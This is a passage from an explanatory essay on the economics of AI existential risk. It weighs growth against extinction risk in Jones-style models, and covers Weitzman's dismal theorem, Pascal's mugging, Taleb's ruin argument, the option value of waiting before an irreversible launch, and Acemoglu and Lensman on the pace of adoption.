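At a curvature of 2 or 3, becoming infinitely rich is barely better than 10% growth. Better medicine makes a much larger difference, because extra wealth can only make a year of life so good, while an extra good year is worth about as much as the one before it. If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model rises from 100 years to 200, and at a curvature of 2 the cut-off for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. This result is awkward for anyone who uses Jones's method to argue for caution, because curing disease is one of the main things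 AI developers promise. Bostrom has built a separate model around life expectancy.

The effect of caring more about the future depends on whether AI also reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate sharply, the cut-off for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 91%. The birth rate stays the same in this case, so the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts all the extra people. Jones also tries a milder case, in which the number of births each year is fixed and everyone lives twice as long. A planner who doesn't discount the future at all would still accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

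### Growth without AI, and pauses

In the first of Jones's models, all growth stops when the AI is switched off, which makes using it look better than it should. The economist Tom Houlden corrected this in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. When he allowed 2% growth without AI, a planner with almost logarithmic utility ran the AI for 15 years instead of 37. With more sharply curved utility, the change was mostly modest.

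Houlden also let the planner delay AI while researchers made it safer. He assumed 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, which a six-month pause would lower to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when the curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. In other cases, the harm from delaying growth outweighed the benefit of the added safety.

He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His first results suggested that any pause was worthwhile only under fairly special conditions. In August 2025 Houlden reported that his code had mistakenly found choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, some pauses are worthwhile, so his original table can't support a claim that pausing is rarely worthwhile. His model also assumes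 that waiting makes AI safer, which Houlden thinks would require investment in safety research.

### Does welfare have a ceiling?

The results in Jones's table differ most between rows. When curvature is above 1, welfare is bounded, so no amount of consumption can raise it above a fixed ceiling. When curvature is 1 or less, welfare is unbounded, and a planner offered infinite consumption would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that economists often use curvatures above 1 for this kind of reason.

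Governments, however, use curvatures lower than 2. The British Treasury's assumptions about diminishing returns imply a curvature of 1 in its discount rate and about 1.3 when it compares rich and poor people in the same year. Putting 1.3 into Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 15% for 10% growth. A government that applied this figure to AI could therefore accept a risk three times as high as Jones's middle row allows.

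The height of the ceiling is also open to dispute. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's objection that someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics. New products may raise the ceiling. In the example worked by hand, if AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 and ordinary growth did not, welfare with AI would be 400 and the cut-off would rise from 7.1% to almost 19%. Economists can use today's wages to estimate what people will pay for a slightly safer job, but can learn very little from them about the best life that future technology could provide.

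### From small risks to large ones

The VSL is estimated from small risks, and people can't keep paying at the same rate as the risks get larger. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculated how much a household with $60,000 would pay if its VSL started at $10 million. It would pay about $990 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death and $9,200 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk, both close to the VSL multiplied by the risk. To remove a 1-in-100 risk it would pay about $48,600, less than half of Jones's $100,000. Hammitt finds even that implausible, because a similar household spends about $54,000 a year in total. The figure would be $31,100 if willingness to pay fell faster as the money ran out, at a rate at the high end of existing estimates.

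This objection cuts Jones's $100,000 by a factor of two or three. Spreading the payments over 10 or 20 years weakens the objection somewhat by making them easier to afford. The objection hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because their precautions lower each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, which is within the range where multiplication still works well.

A second way to price a risk is to ask how much money people would demand to accept it. This seems the better question if they have a right not to be exposed. For large risks, the amount rises much more than proportionally. Someone with Jones's preferences and a curvature of 2 would accept a 1% risk of death in return for consumption about 6% higher for life. For a 10% risk, consumption would have to triple. Above one chance in seven, no sum would be enough. Multiplying the VSL by a large risk therefore understates what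 people would demand to accept it, while overstating what they would pay to avoid it.

### What the calculation counts as a loss

Setting the welfare of death at zero does not distort the arithmetic, since only differences in welfare matter. But the planner then considers only two outcomes, a prosperous life and no life. Like a simple count of deaths, this method therefore treats a loss of control that leaves people rich as harmless. If humans instead survived in lasting misery, zero would be too high. Suppose the misery were as bad as life without AI would have been good. In the example worked by hand, welfare after the catastrophe would then be −325, and the cut-off would fall from 7.1% to 3.7%.

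Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, though he accepts that many readers will disagree. The two are equal in his model partly because births are proportional to population. A population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller than it would have been, so both disasters destroy the same expected share of the future. A planner who thought extinction destroyed something more, such as humanity's value for its own sake, could add that to the loss. If the addition were as large as the total value Jones assigns to life without AI, the cut-off would again be 3.7%.

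### How large a future is at stake

Anyone who counts the value of future generations has to estimate how many people will live in them. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a working paper later published in *Ethics*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the usual estimates are much too high. He disputes Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, from which Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

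Thorstad's first objection is that this treats extinction over a billion years as a single risk, when humanity has to survive every century. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries, it would need to reduce the extinction risk to about two in a million per century. People alive today may be able to make this century safer, but they have little influence over the risk a thousand centuries from now.

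His second objection concerns background risk, the danger that remains from other sources. If the chance of extinction is *r* in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. At 20% a century, that is four. With a billion lives in each, Bostrom's 10^16 lives shrink to 4 billion, and even at 1% a century the total is only about 100 billion. High estimates of existential risk thus weaken one of the main arguments for reducing it, because a future that is likely to end soon anyway contains fewer lives to save. Longtermists can answer that the risk will fall to a very low level once humanity has got through the present period, which would restore most of the lost value. Thorstad largely sets this hypothesis aside in the paper, although the strength of his objection depends heavily on whether it is true.

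Finally, Thorstad doubts that the population will stay large. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, and he cites a projection that if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Long-range population forecasts are very uncertain. But even 20 billion is more than twice the number now alive, so someone who counted future lives equally would still find extinction over three times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

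Thorstad's objections are aimed at longtermists and do not affect the $517 billion that Shulman and Thornley calculate for people already alive. They do affect Jones's cut-offs, because his planner counts people not yet born. A yearly background risk acts like a higher discount rate. Adding a 1% background risk to the example worked by hand raises the effective rate from 2% to 3% and the acceptable AI risk from 7.1% to 8.6%.

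## Arguments that an existential loss cannot be averaged

Jones multiplies the loss from extinction by its probability and weighs the result against a benefit, as do Shulman and Thornley. Some critics think this calculation fails when everyone's survival is at stake. One group argues that the expected loss can be infinite, so it can't be meaningfully weighed against a benefit. Another argues that averages mislead anyone who might lose everything, because a ruined gambler never collects the later winnings that the average includes.

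### How an expected loss becomes infinite

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman gave the first argument its mathematical form, which he called the dismal theorem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used global warming as his example, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other threats that might fit. The argument has three premises:

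1. People have only limited data about a danger, so they don't know how widely its outcomes vary.
2. This ignorance gives the distribution of outcomes a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes grow unlikely only slowly as they grow worse.
3. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption nears zero.

The second premise is the least obvious. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If economists know the standard deviation, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate it from ten observations, they must allow for having guessed too low, and the chance rises to about 1 in 3,700. At ten standard deviations, the chance is about 1 in 10^23 if the standard deviation is known and roughly 1 in a million if it is estimated. More data narrows the gap, but the far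 tail stays fat because disasters rarely appear in a sample.

Weitzman then asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future:

price = *β* × expected value of *c*^(−*γ*)

Here *β* is a discount factor, *c* is future consumption as a fraction of today's, and *γ* is the curvature from Jones's models. With a curvature of 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. Suppose that doubling the number of tenfold falls makes the outcome 1,000 times less likely, as a fat tail might. The worst outcomes then contribute more and more to the price:

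| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Chance, relative to the first row | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| One-hundredth | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| One ten-thousandth | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| One hundred-millionth | 10^16 | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million |

The product of each loss and its probability falls at first, then grows without limit as the losses get larger, so the total is infinite. A larger sample would push back the point where the product starts to grow, but no finite sample would prevent that growth. With a known bell curve, the probabilities would fall fast enough to keep the total finite.

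An infinite expected loss leaves a planner without a best policy. The economist William Nordhaus, Weitzman's main critic, illustrates this with earthquakes in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He imagines engineers who plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years and keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. Planning for rarer earthquakes normally barely changes that distance, but under the conditions of the dismal theorem it might grow to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without ever converging.

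### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus's main reply is that the theorem depends on two doubtful assumptions, a fat enough tail and a utility function that falls without limit. He assumes a fat tail for consumption itself, while Weitzman makes the stronger assumption of a fat tail for its logarithm. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction *c* shrinks in proportion to *c*^*a*, the expected loss is infinite only when the curvature of the utility function is at least 1 + *a*. The expected loss is therefore finite when the tail is moderately fat and the curvature is moderate.

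Nordhaus challenges the assumption that zero consumption has infinitely negative utility by imagining an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under that assumption, people should pay however unlikely the impact is, even at a probability of 10^−1,000,000. Nobody would, so he concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely so.

To test for fat tails, Nordhaus measured how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, and by more than half in about 1%. He estimated *a* at 4.2 for all these falls and about 2.4 for the very worst. The expected loss would then be infinite only with a curvature of at least 3.4, which is higher than economists usually assume. But these falls happened in single countries, which could still trade with the rest of the world and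 receive aid, so they are weak evidence about a global collapse.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the climate evidence. Weitzman averaged 22 studies, added a rough allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases, and estimated a 5% chance of warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C over about two centuries. Nordhaus objected that averaging the extreme estimates of independent studies exaggerates the tail. He used ice-core records to put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a firm upper limit rules out the infinite result. Weitzman had anticipated this reply in his paper, arguing that even if warming had a physical limit, nobody knows how much harm that much warming would do.

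Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the objections and finds only those aimed at the utility function robust. One that he rejects is that Weitzman proved too little. An infinite price for the first extra unit of future consumption means only that people should set something aside, since a guaranteed reserve would keep consumption away from zero. Millner replies that climate policy can't guarantee a reserve, because catastrophe remains possible under many policies. In his extension, damage grows with temperature to the power *d*, and the probability of extreme warming shrinks with temperature to the power *g*. The expected loss stays finite only if

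*g* > 1 + *d* × (curvature − 1)

With *d* and *g* both equal to 2, the loss is finite only if the curvature is below 1.5. Economists use values on both sides of that limit. The British Treasury's 1.3 would give a finite loss, but the commonly used value of 2 would give an infinite one.

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) examined whether estimates of the harm done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide have an infinite expected value. Two of three widely used climate models gave no support to this, while the third supported it at low discount rates. Earlier published estimates gave it qualified support. Nobody has comparable models of an AI catastrophe to test.

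### A finite value for civilisation

Weitzman never claimed that people should pay an infinite amount. To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption, *D*, below which society is in effect dead. The floor depends on *λ*, a society-wide version of the VSL, expressed as a multiple of consumption per person:

*D* = (1 + (*γ* − 1) × *λ*)^(−1 ÷ (*γ* − 1))

The ordinary value of a statistical life (VSL) is roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. With a curvature of 2, that puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thought the value of civilisation was presumably much higher. Raising *λ* to 1,000 lowers the floor to 0.1%, and people would then give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe.

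That figure depends heavily on *λ*. The same people would give up 33% of their consumption if *λ* were 100, but about 3% if it were 6, the ratio Jones uses for a year of life. There is no market for small reductions in the risk to civilisation from which to estimate *λ*, and Weitzman didn't claim to know its value.

Weitzman also denied that a finite answer solved the problem. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, had argued that the theorem's conditions were too limited to cover many uncertain situations. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that any method of removing the infinity leaves a very large number, whose size depends on obscure choices about where to cut off the tail. He wanted economists to publish results under many different assumptions and to tell politicians openly when those assumptions determine the answer.

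The objection has less force against a calculation about extinction than against one about extreme warming. Warming has many possible degrees of severity, and the analyst has to add up the expected losses from all of them. Extinction is a single outcome, so once a planner assigns it a finite loss, the expected loss is that figure multiplied by the probability of extinction. Both numbers may be badly wrong, but the result is still finite. It is harder to set an upper limit on the loss from permanent disempowerment, because any misery among the survivors could last a very long time.

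Capping every individual's loss may not keep society's loss finite. Millner shows that under one standard way of combining people's preferences, society can treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad even though no individual does. The most risk-averse people can then dominate the total, even if they are a vanishingly small share of the population.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Giving extinction an enormous but finite value raises a different problem, because even a remote chance of catastrophe can then outweigh everything else. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such calculations fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it for losses as well as gains. For losses, it is the view that for every bad outcome, there is some disaster so extreme that a tiny chance of it is worse.

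In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a magical reward the next day. Pascal values the money in the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100, and because he maximises expected utility, he hands over the wallet. The story involves no infinities, so banning infinite values would not change the outcome.

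*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the story in a pub, where the mugger argues for a free pint without claiming magical powers. The argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. The advice is sensible, because someone who assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion cannot tell it from one a thousand times smaller, and an error of that size would make Pascal's bargain a bad deal.

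Fanaticism doesn't consistently favour caution either. A tiny chance that AI will destroy a vast future has to be weighed against a tiny chance that AI will save that future from something else. With 10^16 lives at stake on both sides, a difference of one in a billion between the two probabilities is worth 10 million lives in expectation, so the decision depends on a difference that nobody can estimate.

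Refusing to be fanatical has its own drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with a 99.9% chance of working. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the ticket promises 10^50,000 years with less than 1 chance in 10^21 of working, so its owner almost certainly dies that night.

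Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such prospects must accept one of three conclusions:

- It is reckless, meaning it favours giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain.
- It is timid, meaning that at some point it allows people to refuse any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a slight fall in the chance of winning.
- It denies that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C.

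The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good things can get, as Jones's models do when the curvature is above 1. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit on how bad things can get even less plausible, because extra years of terrible life don't seem to become less bad as they add up. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid fanaticism about catastrophes by saying that additional misery eventually stops mattering.

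In *In Defence of Fanaticism*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion because he thinks the alternatives are worse. If value has a ceiling, the worth of saving people today can depend on how many happy lives there have been in distant times and places. A decision about AI might then depend on what life was like in an ancient civilisation. Russell calls another of Wilkinson's arguments the Indology argument, after the study of India. Roughly, someone who rejects fanaticism may have to make a choice while knowing that further research into ancient India would lead her to reverse it, whatever the research found.

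In 2019, Bradley Monton proposed a simpler solution, which is to treat sufficiently tiny probabilities as zero. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a threshold of one in a quadrillion would have let Pascal keep his wallet. Weitzman thought such cut-offs arbitrary. They can also hide a serious danger. Suppose regulators ignore any risk below 1 in a million, and a million separate experiments each carry an independent 1-in-2-million chance of extinction. Every experiment would be approved, but together they would carry a 39% chance of extinction. Regulators could avoid this by applying the threshold to the whole programme, provided they knew in advance that there would be a million experiments.

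### When the risk is in whole per cents

These puzzles matter much less if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or more. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. No reasonable threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities would exclude a 1% chance. People already act on smaller risks, as Americans did during Covid-19.

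A critic can still reply that the true chance is one in a billion. This is a serious dispute about evidence, because nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe. But it would be a mistake to accept a 1% estimate and then refuse to act on it because the argument sounds like Pascal's mugging. The mugger's offer is absurd because the probability is minute, and a large loss doesn't make a 1% probability any smaller.

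Fanaticism becomes a problem again when people decide how much risk to accept. Suppose precautions could cut the risk from 1% to 1 in 10 billion. Someone who counts only the living and someone who counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives would both want those precautions, but they would disagree about when to stop. At 1 in 10 billion, the first would expect fewer than one death, while the second would still expect to lose a million lives and would have reason to keep spending.

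### Ruin and repeated gambles

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that no benefit can justify a risk of ruin for everyone. Ruin is a loss after which no further gains or losses are possible. A bank that makes thousands of small loans can rely on averages because profits on some make up for losses on others, but a gambler who loses everything on the tenth bet can't win it back on an eleventh. They reason that a society that keeps taking risks of ruin will almost certainly be ruined in the end.

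If 100 people each take one gamble with a 1% chance of ruin, on average one of them is ruined and the other 99 keep their winnings. If one person takes the gamble 100 times, the chance of ruin is 63%. For a risk *p* that stays the same and is independent each time, the chance of ruin after *n* gambles is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If every release of a new AI system carried a chance of ending humanity, the risk would add up as follows:

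| Number of releases | 1% risk each | 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 69 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

If a regulator approved each release separately because its 1% risk of extinction seemed tolerable, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% by the sixty-ninth release.

Averages can be misleading even when nobody is completely ruined. Suppose a coin toss increases a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The average return is (50% − 40%) ÷ 2, or 5% a round. But one head and one tail turn $100 into $150 and then $90. The typical growth factor per round is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, about 0.95, so a gambler with ordinary luck loses about 5% a round.

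After 100 rounds, the average gambler who started with $100 has about $13,000. The median gambler has 52 cents, and about 86% have lost money. A few enormous winners raise the average, so a group that agreed beforehand to share its winnings could do very well. Humanity has no other humanities to share with, so if it loses the gamble, no winners can compensate it.

### Does ruin defeat expected utility?

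The argument that small risks of ruin add up to near-certain ruin applies only when the risks are repeated. A 1% risk taken once and followed by lasting safety remains a 1% risk. Jones models such a case, in which AI poses a single, immediate risk of extinction. Defenders of Taleb's argument can reply that people who accept one such gamble usually accept others, and AI developers do release one system after another. But that is a reason to evaluate the whole series of releases together, which an ordinary expected-value calculation can also do.

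The formula also assumes that the risk of each release stays the same. If each release carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 1%, the total would never exceed about 2%. The risks may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this kind of technology would kill everyone at the first release, and a 99% chance that it is harmless. Then 69 releases carry the same 1% risk as one. But later systems might be more capable and more dangerous, and then the table would understate the total.

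An aversion to ruin is also compatible with expected utility. Most of the trouble with the coin toss comes from averaging dollars instead of utility. A gambler with logarithmic utility would refuse to stake everything on the toss, because doing so lowers expected utility, but would stake a quarter of the money each time, because wealth would then typically grow by about 0.6% a round. Partial stakes aren't possible with an existential risk, since nobody can expose only a quarter of humanity to a technology that would kill everyone.

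Logarithmic utility of wealth goes further and makes total loss infinitely bad. A gambler with that utility would reject any chance of losing everything, whatever the prize, which is Taleb's conclusion. But as with Nordhaus's asteroid, this again implies paying $10 trillion to prevent something that will never happen. If ruin has a finite value, the gambler can be extremely cautious without being absurd. Weitzman notes that his *λ* resembles an economic measure of such caution, the "fear of ruin" coefficient from 1977, and that later work showed this coefficient to be essentially the same as a VSL.

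Taleb's argument is hardest to apply when every available path carries some risk of ruin. A society that refuses AI still faces background risk from pandemics, nuclear war and whatever comes next. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, and that AI would halve it after a one-time extinction risk of 5%. The chances of survival would be:

| Period | With AI | Without AI |
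|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 92.7% | 95.1% |
| 100 years | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| 200 years | 86.0% | 81.9% |

Refusing AI is safer for the first century and more dangerous after that. Neither path avoids ruin, so a rule against accepting any risk of ruin would forbid both. The paths can still be ranked by their chances of survival, but only after choosing a time horizon and estimating the risks of each. Over an unlimited period, any constant yearly risk makes extinction almost certain, so ranking the paths requires comparing how long humanity survives. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at a yearly risk of 0.1%, and 2,000 years at 0.05%.

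## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

A society can delay choosing between using AI and permanently refusing it. Waiting is valuable when a step can't be undone and people expect to learn more before taking it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, established that a planner who compares options only by today's average estimates undervalues waiting in such cases. This holds even if no loss is infinite and the planner cares only about expected value.

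### Launching now or waiting a year

A developer has built a new system. If it is safe, launching it now is worth 100. If it is unsafe, launching it costs 1,000 and nobody can reverse the damage. The chance that it is unsafe is 8%, so the expected value is

launch now = 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = +12

A planner who stops there approves the launch. But suppose a year's delay would cut the benefit to 90 and give researchers time for a perfect test. The developer would then launch only a safe system:

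wait = 0.92 × 90 = +82.8

Waiting is worth more because the developer can now act differently in the 8% of cases where launching would be a disaster, though the system itself is no safer than before.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the test is imperfect. If the test catches a share *s* of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 82.8 − 80 × (1 − *s*). Waiting is then better than launching now if the test catches more than 11.5% of unsafe systems. False alarms raise that threshold, to about 22% if the test wrongly rejects one safe system in ten. If the developer learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth only 2.8, so the developer should launch now.

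| Loss if unsafe | Unsafe systems the test catches | Launch now | Wait, then launch if the system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | +12 | +82.8 |
| 1,000 | Half | +12 | +42.8 |
| 1,000 | None | +12 | +2.8 |
| 10,000 | All | −708 | +82.8 |
| 10,000 | Half | −708 | −317.2 |
| 50, then withdrawal | All | +88 | +82.8 |

Never launching has a value of zero, so when the loss is 10,000, a developer whose test catches only half of unsafe systems should not launch even a system that passes. Launching would make sense only if the test caught about 90% of unsafe systems. A weak test can be a good reason to wait even if passing it doesn't justify a launch.

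### Why later benefits don't count against waiting

Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of learning before an irreversible step. In the example, it is the value of waiting with a perfect test minus the value of waiting without one, or 82.8 − 2.8 = 80. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that this number is never negative, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. Delay also loses something, here 9.2, and in other cases the loss may exceed the value of the information. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that an irreversible act must be a mistake.

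In Fisher and Hanemann's version of the model, a society can develop a piece of land now or later. Developing it now brings an extra early benefit *b*. There is a probability *q* that development will turn out to do a net harm *h*, and the society will find out before the second period. It should wait if

*q* × *h* > *b*

The benefit of successful development in the second period doesn't appear in this condition, because a society that waits and gets good news will develop the land then and receive that benefit anyway.

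Diffuse benefits count against a delay only to the extent that the delay destroys them. If AI would eventually make everyone rich and healthy, that is a strong reason against refusing it forever but a much weaker reason against waiting. Some of the losses from delay are permanent, though, such as the lives of people who die before a cure arrives.

### How long to wait

The developer can repeat the same comparison each year. Suppose each year of delay lowers the benefit of a safe system by 10, and each year of research catches half of the unsafe systems that earlier tests missed. If launching an unsafe system causes a loss of 1,000, the expected value is 12 with no delay, 42.8 after one year, 53.6 after two, 54.4 after three and 50.2 after four. The developer should therefore wait three years and launch if the system has passed every test. Judged at the outset, this plan has a 1% chance of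 ending in the launch of an unsafe system.

With a loss of 10,000, the best wait is six years. A loss ten times as large only doubles the wait, because each year of research halves the remaining danger. If research progressed more slowly or stalled, it could be best to launch much earlier or not at all. The case for a pause therefore depends on how people would use the time.

### Release and watch

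In the last row of the table, an unsafe system does 50 units of damage before the developer withdraws it. Waiting for the test would prevent an expected 4 units of damage but lose 9.2 units of benefit, so launching now is better. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the damage exceeds 115 units.

As with the invented drug, using most consumer products is often the best way to find out what is wrong with them, and the manufacturer can then recall them. Releasing a product to a small group first means that fewer people are exposed to any defects.

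A launch can't serve as a test if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe. This matters even when the loss is finite. A loss of 1,000 is small enough for the launch to pass an ordinary benefit-cost test, but launching now still gives up most of the value that waiting would secure.

### When the prospect of learning justifies caution

According to the OECD, analysts can build the value of waiting into a benefit-cost calculation when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Those conditions are enough to justify waiting before an all-or-nothing choice like the launch, provided that the information is worth more than what is lost by delaying. They aren't always enough when people choose how much of something to do.

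Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out a general condition under which expecting better information is a reason for restraint today. Roughly, the condition is that one more unit of use today does more expected future harm if people will learn and adjust than if they must keep acting on their present beliefs. This need not hold, because people who learn can also cut back later if the news is bad.

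Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this condition to harms that build up with use, such as greenhouse gases or exposure to asbestos. They found two opposing effects:

- Better information will help people make better decisions later, so they can expect to be better off. That makes them more willing to consume today.
- People will also react more strongly to what they learn, so their future is more uncertain from today's point of view. A prudent person prepares for that by consuming less today.

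The second effect outweighs the first if prudence, which measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. In Jones's utility function, prudence is (1 + *γ*) ÷ *c* and risk aversion is *γ* ÷ *c*, where *γ* is the curvature and *c* is consumption, so the condition holds only if *γ* is below 1.

In one numerical example, with a curvature of 0.5, the prospect of better information cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4. If people also can't remove the pollutant faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2. With a curvature of 2, the prospect of better information raises consumption without that constraint and has no consistent effect with it.

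A curvature above 1 makes people in Jones's models unwilling to gamble their lives for wealth, but in this model it makes the prospect of learning a reason to use more of a harmful substance now. This complicates the case for caution, since both the British Treasury's value of 1.3 and the commonly used value of 2 are above 1.

How much this objection matters for AI depends on the kind of catastrophe. A single launch that might kill everyone is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting applies regardless of the curvature. Gradual disempowerment is more like a pollutant, since people could hand over a little more control each year. Irreversibility still favours restraint there, but the other effects could offset it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, and does so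 whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to use the information.

### Precautions can be irreversible too

Some precautions also use up resources that nobody can get back. Firms usually can't recover what they have invested, but Pindyck notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that they can often delay investing until they know more. In 1996, the economist Charles Kolstad applied this reasoning to pollution. If a society builds equipment to control a pollutant and then learns that the pollutant is nearly harmless, it can't get its money back. Gollier and colleagues report that this second kind of irreversibility makes early precaution a mistake in Kolstad's model.

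In a hypothetical case, a society can spend 30 units on a safety system that has no other use. There is an 8% chance that the danger it guards against is real, and researchers will know within a year. If a real danger would do 100 units of harm during that year, the expected loss from waiting is 8 units from the harm plus 2.4 from possibly having to buy the system later. The total of 10.4 is less than 30, so the society should wait. If the harm would be 1,000 units, the expected loss from waiting is 82.4, so the society should buy the system now.

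Buying the safety system and going without it can both lead to irreversible losses, but those losses may not be equal. A society that buys the system can lose at most its price, while the loss from going without it may have no such limit. A precaution that permanently prevented people from building AI would be different, because it would also close off an option. A temporary pause keeps that option open only if people are able and willing to end it.

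### Slower adoption of AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI while still learning how dangerous it is. In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date. Some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back, and the harm they do would increase as the technology became more capable.

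A sector should adopt when

gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

Every year without a disaster makes a later one less likely, so more sectors adopt the technology as time passes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the initial probability of a disaster ever happening is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The technology spreads slowly at first, then faster, and reaches every sector after about 40 years.

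That applies to a technology that raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year. If it raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower in this case because the harm from a disaster also grows faster, and a short delay matters less when the future will be so much richer. This result holds only if the harm exceeds what the technology produces. If the harm is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

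The 60-year figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast. At the 4% annual discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman use, a permanent harm that grows by 2.6% a year counts as 71 times the first year's harm, while one that grows by 3.8% counts as 500 times. Much of the extra delay comes from growth being so close to the discount rate. The sums become infinite once growth reaches 4%, so the model can't be used with these settings for the 10% growth that Jones considers. In the model, people also survive the disaster, and half of the affected sectors then return to the old technology.

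Private firms adopt too early in this model because they ignore some of the harm to other people. A uniform tax on using the technology would slow them down, but it can't change which sectors adopt first, and some of the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider letting low-harm sectors choose freely while barring high-harm sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

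### Can people learn without building the system?

All of this assumes that knowledge arrives during the delay. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it arrives at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology, even if none do. They justify this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk.

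Fisher and Hanemann had already identified this as the crucial question for land and natural resources. A company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea floor, but biologists can study a forest's plants for useful medicines while the forest is still standing. The case for some development is stronger if only development can produce the information. How much development is justified depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

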